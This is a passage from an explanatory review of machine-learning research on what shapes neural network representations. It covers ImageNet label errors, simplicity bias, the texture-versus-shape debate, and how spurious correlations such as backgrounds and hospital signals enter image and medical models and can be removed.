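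A separate analysis suggests that much of the difference lies in how strongly each network represents various features, which affects measures of representational similarity. When the researchers let a linear model reweight the features to predict the brain scans, the eight-class networks came close to the 1,000-class network but didn't match it; that took 32 classes. The 1,000-class network evidently contained much of the relevant information, but weighted it differently. The equal spacing produced by neural collapse may contribute, since with 1,000 labels a cat and a dog belong to separate classes just as a cat and a truck do, while a coarse label can put both animals in the same class.

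Two further experiments used labels that did not come from a pretrained image model. In one, the researchers combined three distinctions (natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor) to make eight classes. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into these classes, and the researchers corrected its work by hand. The network trained on them matched the 1,000-class network on the brain scans and beat it on the human judgments, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's eight classes. The other experiment used broad categories from WordNet as its classes. These networks needed 10 classes to beat the 1,000-class network on human judgments and 57 to beat it on brain scans.

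The results show that the effect doesn't depend on copying CLIP. But the three distinctions weren't a neutral choice. Mehta and Bonner picked them because neuroscientists had already found that visual cortex is organised along similar lines.

A network can also agree well with human judgments and still be unable to make fine distinctions. An eight-class network can't name a dog's breed, and the researchers accept that detailed recognition requires further learning. The human judgments compare objects as different as a gorilla, an engine and asparagus, so a representation that separates animals, food and vehicles will tend to match them. If people had picked the odd one out of three terriers, training on finer labels might have produced a closer match.

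### Where the categories come from

The 1,000 ImageNet categories that are standard in such comparisons have a fairly haphazard history. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition chose them. In 2010, they drew categories at random from those ImageNet had taken from WordNet, then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011, they changed 321 categories, partly because a program can't draw a box around something like "New Zealand beach". In 2012, they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task more detailed, and that list became the standard. It has 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Mehta and Bonner used the 2010 list, from before the organisers added the dog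 breeds.

ImageNet's organisers labelled the images by searching the web for each category's name and paying online workers to confirm that the results showed it. The workers saw one proposed label at a time, with no alternatives. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) shows how this produced mistakes. For example, a worker could accept "quill" as the label for a feather boa because they weren't told that "feather boa" was also a category.

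Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images and found five errors, or 0.3 percent. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including the 3.8 percent of images that show no ImageNet category. A third of the images needed more than one label. The organisers had split the test and validation images at random from the same pool, so the gap probably reflects the stricter standard used by Volkov's team, who considered all the categories and rewrote some definitions. The new labels will contain errors too, because the seven annotators were not wildlife experts.

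Labelling mistakes can be even more common in benchmarks of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 to 44 percent of the labels in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, so some images that seem hard for models are just mislabelled.

Some categories are themselves confused. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, give many examples:

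| Category | What its images show |
|---|---|
| "Tiger cat" | Striped house cats, South American wild cats and tigers |
| "Canoe" | Only kayaks in the validation set |
| "Black-footed ferret" | One black-footed ferret among 50 validation images, and mostly domestic ferrets |
| "Sunglass" | Sunglasses, although WordNet defines it as a lens for starting fires |

The model OpenCLIP classified 57 percent of the "tiger cat" images in ImageNet's training set as tabby cats and 24 percent as tigers. ImageNet also has a separate "tiger" category, so if the two categories are the same size, about one tiger in five is labelled "tiger cat". A network that can't distinguish these tigers from the others minimises its loss by giving "tiger cat" a probability of about 0.2 for every tiger. It can do better only by finding some accidental difference between the two sets of photographs. The shared label also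 pushes the network to represent tigers and house cats more similarly, though Yang and colleagues' results suggest that they would remain distinguishable. A high average score for such a category can hide failures on one of its subgroups.

Models trained on ImageNet's labels seem to have learned some of these peculiarities. When Volkov and colleagues switched to the corrected labels, the accuracy of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, while that of the supervised image classifier EVA-02 rose only from 91.3 to 91.4 percent. EVA-02 had less room to improve, but a model that has learned how ImageNet uses a name will also lose some points when the labels are corrected to match the name's actual meaning.

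## When several features would do, which does a network rely on?

Labels rarely determine which property of an input a network should use. Suppose every malignant lesion in the training photographs is dark and lopsided, and every benign one is pale and round. A classifier can use the colour, the outline or any mixture of the two, and all these solutions have the same training loss. They would classify a dark, round lesion differently, but the training set contains none. Which solution the network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

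Even a linear model has such a bias. Let $z_1$ (colour) and $z_2$ (outline) both be 1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones. Suppose they reach the model at different sizes, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the model computes the score

$$s = w_1 a_1 z_1 + w_2 a_2 z_2$$

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its input, so weights that start at 0 grow in the ratio $a_1 : a_2$. The two features then contribute to the score in the ratio $a_1^2 : a_2^2$. If the colour signal is twice as large as the outline signal, it supplies 80 percent of the score, and the model will classify a dark, round lesion as malignant.

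### Redundant and unequal features

Researchers have little control over which features predict the label in natural photographs. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) therefore generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, and used linear probes to test which features the upper layers represented.

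Before any training, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training, so colour remained more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. In some layers, the less favoured feature became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label correctly.

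*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies led to the photograph being used.

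A network may even prefer the less reliable feature. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which needed a nonlinear computation. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, but the network preferred the easy feature even when the easy one matched only 80 percent of the time. However, the network had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to learn the hard feature well.

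Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that such experiments can confound. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data. In one test, one feature was right 90 percent of the time and the other 85 percent. When they amplified the less predictive feature to 64 times the size of the other, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias. The two features sometimes disagreed, so there was a single best weighting for a linear model to find. One layer of nonlinear units was enough to create the bias, and more layers increased it.

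Size in the picture had a similar effect. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, an image classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

### When the task requires both features

Lampinen and colleagues removed the option of ignoring a feature. They trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs and gave it two outputs, one for each of these features:

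$$z_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad z_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. Knowing three of these four inputs still leaves the hard feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network gains nothing from a partial solution. The remaining 27 inputs are noise.

By the end of training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of that layer's first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

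The network relied on the hard feature despite its small share of the representation. The researchers computed the difference between the activations for the feature's two values, then shifted the activations by multiples of that difference, in either direction. This reversed the network's answers for the hard feature and left those for the easy one unchanged, except when the shift was extremely large. Reversing answers for the hard feature took a much smaller shift than reversing answers for the easy one. Tools that look for the largest patterns in a representation can therefore miss something the network depends on.

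Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature before adding the other, to test whether learning order caused the gap. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. The gap narrowed when networks started with the hard feature, but the easy one still dominated.

A second possible cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or check separately for "$X$ without $Y$" and "$Y$ without $X$". These intermediate results also take up variance, but a measure based only on the final answer misses much of it. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with a separate indicator for every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for four inputs). Any function of those inputs is a weighted sum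 of the indicators, so this measure also counts the intermediate results.

| Training | Variance due to the hard feature's value | Variance due to all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Smaller gap, easy feature ahead | No gap, or hard feature slightly ahead |

So the gap seems to arise both because networks learn hard features later and because they spread them over more varied patterns. Hermann and Lampinen's earlier results fit the second cause. Two networks trained to recognise texture, the hardest of their three visual features, had a representational similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for two trained on shape.

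Prevalence also mattered. Lampinen and colleagues compared equally difficult features present in 50 or 10 percent of the examples and found that the rarer ones accounted for less variance. They suggest that common features get more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. Some of the difference may simply reflect how variance depends on prevalence. A feature that is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs and moves the representation by a distance $d$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. That is $0.25d^2$ for the common feature and $0.09d^2$ for the rare one, so the rare feature would account for about a third as much variance even if the network treated both alike.

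In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to take up more variance. So did features with more possible values, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence rather than whether that noun is plural.

### Why some features come first, and when the order changes

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a mathematical account of learning order. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, the weights for each pattern in the data at first grow exponentially:

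$$u_k(t) \approx \epsilon\, e^{s_k t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the starting size and $s_k$ is the strength of the link between pattern $k$ and the target. If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, the stronger one reaches size 1 at $t = \ln(1000)/2 \approx 3.45$, when the weaker one has reached only 0.03. In a nonlinear network where both features predict the same label, the first one learned may by then have removed most of the error that would have trained the second.

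Zhang and colleagues extend the account to convolutional networks and simplified forms of attention, where a simple solution is one the network can express with few units. The network first learns a solution that uses one effective unit, then one that uses two, and so on. With a different initialization, the same architectures can learn smoothly instead of in stages. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar progression from simple to complex statistics in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

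The optimizer can change which feature dominates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that depended on the digit. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned the digit's shape first and still relied on it more at the end of training. Those trained with the Muon optimizer learned both features at once and ended up relying more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon instead did better than gradient descent on images without the pixel. A single pixel is a simpler clue than a handwritten digit by most standards, so the order in which features are learned evidently depends on their strength in the input as well as their simplicity.

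The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A solution $p$ costs

$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, $N$ is the number of examples and $\ell(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with it. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to $N = 1{,}000/0.4 = 2{,}500$ examples, and the shape rule is cheaper beyond that.

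To test this, the researchers trained networks on coloured digits with small watermarks, varying how complex and how reliable the features were. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. The researchers based the description length $L(p)$ on how much data a network needed to learn each feature alone, so it measures how easily that kind of network learns a feature, not how simple the feature is independently of the network. More data did not always lead networks to a better feature, because with enough examples they moved from the digit's shape to complicated watermarks that predicted the training labels better but could fail elsewhere.

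Networks may seem to prefer simple features partly because those features are more common. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour whatever occurs most often, and that frequent patterns in nature or in collected data happen to be simple. Lampinen and colleagues' main experiment is evidence against frequency being the whole explanation, because its easy and hard features were equally common.

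### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known claim about feature preference is that convolutional networks trained on natural photographs rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 percent, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 percent.

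The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet that replaced each photograph's texture with that of a random painting. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 percent, so the architecture could use shape but had little need to on ordinary ImageNet. A related network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10 percent of the repainted ones.

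Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test itself. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture cue covers more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

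Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts mainly the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

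| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The comparison between people and networks is fair because both saw the same altered images. Comparing different alterations across the columns is riskier. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. A larger drop in accuracy may therefore partly reflect a harsher alteration.

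The two methods can give different results for the same network. Conflicting cues show which feature the network follows when two features point to different answers, while suppression shows whether it can still answer correctly without one of them. Suppose a network gives "cat" 2 points for a cat's shape and 3 for its fur, and answers with the highest-scoring category as long as it has more than 1 point. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points for the skin and "cat" gets 2 for the shape, so the network prefers texture. But if someone smooths away the fur of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points, and if someone scrambles the shape instead, it gets 3. The network answers correctly both times, so it does not depend on either feature alone.

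Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find problems with both approaches. A shape score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. The team built a new test from separate pictures of shapes and textures, and recorded how highly the network ranked the correct category among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the conflicting-cue images, where 0.5 means no preference. But the team chose categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, for the shape pictures and categories with distinctive textures, such as brain coral, for the texture pictures. The result therefore shows that the network can use both kinds of cue when they are clear, but it doesn't show which the network would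 rely on when they conflict.

### What changes between kinds of image

Simple networks, image classifiers and transformers all tend to rely on features that are easy to extract and learned early, though there are exceptions. For image classifiers, which features those are depends heavily on the images. When Burgert and colleagues applied their method to other fields, networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images depended most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. All of these networks were ResNet-50s, so differences in architecture can't explain the contrast.

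The bias can also occur within a single kind of feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks where texture identifies the class. Networks often relied on a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes in brightness or colour), even though the many high-frequency components that carry fine detail predicted the class better.

Relying on colour or texture is therefore not a fault in itself. Colour can be a real sign of disease in a tissue sample, and it causes errors only where its link to the diagnosis does not hold. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features training will favour, but the prediction can fail. In Lampinen and colleagues' image task, networks with shortcut connections favoured shape even though they had learned it more slowly than colour or texture. This bias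 reversed when the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values.

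## How do spurious correlations enter a model, and what removes them?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A decision rule that relies on one is a shortcut. A network's tendency to use easy features makes shortcuts more likely, but training can produce them even without that tendency, because a shortcut may be the most accurate rule for the training data.

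Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the two are equally common. The background, water or land, matches the bird's class in 95 percent of the photographs. The visible bird, sometimes small or half hidden, indicates the right class in 90 percent. Within each class, the two clues go wrong independently of each other. The most accurate way to combine them is to add their log-odds:

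$$s = b\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + v\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.94\,b + 2.20\,v$$

Here $b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, $v$ is 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it doesn't, and the classifier answers "waterbird" when $s$ is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the classifier follows the background whenever the two disagree. It is right 95 percent of the time overall, but 0 percent of the time when the background doesn't match the bird's class. A classifier that used only the bird's appearance would be right 90 percent of the time whether or not the background matched, but 5 points less accurate overall. Training on more photographs from the same source would not change this.

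Researchers use Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, to study spurious correlations. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 models on versions of the dataset that varied in how strongly bird type correlated with background. They then tested the models on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

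| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network's scores were close to the sum of a score for the background alone and one for the bird alone, as in the formula. Accuracy did not fall to 0, probably because a clear view of a real bird is a stronger clue than a hazy one and can outweigh the background. More surprisingly, on the grey images, which had no background, even the network that had never seen a mismatch recognised birds about as well as the others. However, all three networks had started from ImageNet training, so they may have learned some of what they needed there.

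### Hospitals, scanners and patients

In medical images, the hospital can be spuriously correlated with the diagnosis, just as the background can be with the object in a photograph. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images and measured its AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

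The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the two-hospital test. That rule can't distinguish between patients within a single hospital, where the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Another network correctly identified an image's hospital more than 99.9 percent of the time.

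To isolate the effect of the correlation, Zech and colleagues built training cohorts with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When one rate was roughly ten times the other, the network improved on new images from the two training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data included only 39 images with pneumonia. The original pooled network also did better in Indiana than networks trained at one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest harm was that the internal test overstated the network's accuracy.

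*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other documented medical shortcuts, including chest drains in X-rays and surgical markings on skin. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains finds patients doctors have already diagnosed.

Medical images can also reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't see in a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. The researchers did not find the source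 of the signal.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups. Both studies trained networks specifically to predict demographics, so they show what demographic information the images contain, but not whether a diagnostic model uses it.

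### Medical foundation models

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models for tissue slides and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. Its robustness index compares how much cancer type and medical centre each account for the similarity between an image and its 50 nearest neighbours. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, which means that cancer type mattered more than medical centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), classifiers could identify the centre with 93 to 99 percent accuracy from the representations of nine of the ten models, and incorrect diagnoses tended to match those of similar images from the same centre. A later analysis by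 Kömen and others found that none of 20 models was fully robust.

Centres differ in both their patients and their equipment. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) removed the differences between patients by comparing scans of the same specimens from several machines. The representations still tended to cluster by scanner rather than by specimen. Adding a training objective reduced the variation between scanners and improved prediction of a cancer mutation.

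Erasing the hospital's signal can leave a model almost as good at identifying disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on the pathology model UNI in which an added layer lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But erasing the hospital's signal doesn't always make a model work at a new site.

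In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested eight representations on 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. They used linear probes to identify the type of MRI scan, which is set on the scanner and determines which tissues look bright. The probes worked within each dataset for every representation, but for most representations, a probe trained on 16 datasets failed on the seventeenth.

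Transfer between datasets failed because their representations separated the same categories along different directions. If two types of scan differ from east to west in one dataset and from north to south in another, a line that separates them in the first won't separate them in the second, and shifting all the points doesn't help. None of the four methods of removing the dataset's signal improved transfer. Two models with broad medical training, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, did transfer, while two brain-specific models did no better than an untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov tested scan type and sex but not disease, because the datasets' disease labels barely overlap.

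Recent general-purpose models can also respond to a patient's stated demographics. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 286 cases with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Because the study made many comparisons, some of the ten differences could be due to chance.

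### Training for the worst group

The simplest remedy is to change how much each example counts. In the bird example, each matched group holds 47.5 percent of the photographs and each mismatched group holds 2.5 percent. Weighting each matched photograph by 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53 and each mismatched one by 0.25/0.025 = 10 gives all four groups equal influence. In the weighted data, the background matches the bird half of the time, so its log-odds fall to 0 and the best classifier uses only the bird.

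*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to balance data. Researchers can discard examples from the larger groups, draw examples from the smaller groups more often, or give more weight to the smaller groups' losses. Discarding is wasteful because every group must shrink to the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so only 224 of the 4,795 images would remain. The other two methods keep every example and are equivalent on average, but each can substantially lower worst-group accuracy on some datasets.

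Another approach is to minimise the worst group's loss directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the whole network, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The best-known version, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. In the bird example, no method can exceed 90 percent accuracy on the worst group, because that accuracy can't be higher than the equally weighted average over all four groups, which is at most 90 percent.

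Both approaches need to know the group of every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, last-layer retraining, needs this only for a small set:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
3. Collect a small set of labelled examples with equal numbers from each group, preferably ones the network has not seen.
4. Compute their representations and fit a new linear head to them.

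In the bird example, the encoder would still represent both $b$ and $v$, and only the weights 2.94 and 2.20 would change. Retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before this one. The method splits the training examples into two halves by how clearly each one's representation belongs to its own class, since examples that contradict the shortcut tend to fit poorly. It penalises the network for differences between the halves, then retrains a head on each of several saved encoders and keeps the best encoder-head pair. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1 percent of the training images show blond men. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

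| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to a first network's errors | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Held-out set | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

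The scores come from separate papers with different procedures, so small gaps between them mean little. The improvement over ordinary training is much larger, but last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 92.1 to 87.2 percent on CivilComments. Improvements on benchmarks also may not carry over to hospitals. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites evidence that, under fair rules for choosing models, methods designed to generalise to new settings rarely beat ordinary training.

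### Represented but badly weighted

If changing only the head fixes most of the problem, the encoder must already have represented the useful feature. Wang and colleagues' results support this. Four versions of their first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but by only 1.25 points with retrained heads.

Hill and colleagues asked why retraining on held-out data sometimes seemed to help even when those data were as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the training examples of a class converge on one point, but found little sign of it in normal training. They then varied the balance of both datasets. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the balance was worse. Methods that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for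 instance by giving more weight to examples the network had got wrong.

Retraining the head fails if the encoder lacks the feature or represents it in a form that a linear head can't use. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the first case on images like those in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where networks ignored a car or truck joined to a handwritten digit. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new linear classifier could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, but at 100 percent it no longer could. When clothing or another digit replaced the vehicle, the classifier could identify the replacement even at 100 percent. The outcome therefore depends on how strong the correlation is and how much harder the useful feature is to learn than the spurious one.

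The method is also less effective against texture bias. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs raised its share of shape answers only from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, much less than training the whole network on them did. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data, retraining could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

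A model can score well on the chosen groups and still have other weaknesses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most existing methods.

A model's uncertainty estimates can also be less reliable for the worst group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that 90 percent of the sets contain the right one. In one case, the sets contained the right label for 89 percent of all images but only 51 percent of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's figure by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining. With separate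 thresholds, the training method changed that figure by at most 2.4 points. However, both tasks had only two labels, so a set containing both was always right. Robust training still tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, and therefore more informative.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

All these methods need someone to suspect the background, the hospital or the identity term, or at least to have data that expose it. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and writes suspected patterns as small true-or-false programs, such as a check for the word "never". Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. A language model rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the right answer, and a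 second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops on the rewritten examples, the classifier was using the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the older model BERT used nine and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model depended on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data. A correlation in the training data therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the shortcut.

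The same programs can sort examples into groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, about the same as the 70.1 percent that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human group labels. The search found terms for six of the benchmark's eight identities but missed "male" and "female". On MNLI, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen encoder spreads the relevant syntactic patterns in a way that a new last layer can't reweight. UNMASK can't find a shortcut that no simple program can express, such as a writing style.

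*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a pipeline that needs no access to the classifier's internals. It silences short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model extracts the recurring concepts. The pipeline accepts a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

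The researchers tested the pipeline on five classifiers, each trained on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second sound. To see which classifiers had learned a shortcut, they compared accuracy on recordings with and without the second sound, averaging accuracy on the target class with accuracy on the rest.

| Target and accompanying sound | With it | Without it | What the pipeline reported |
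|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
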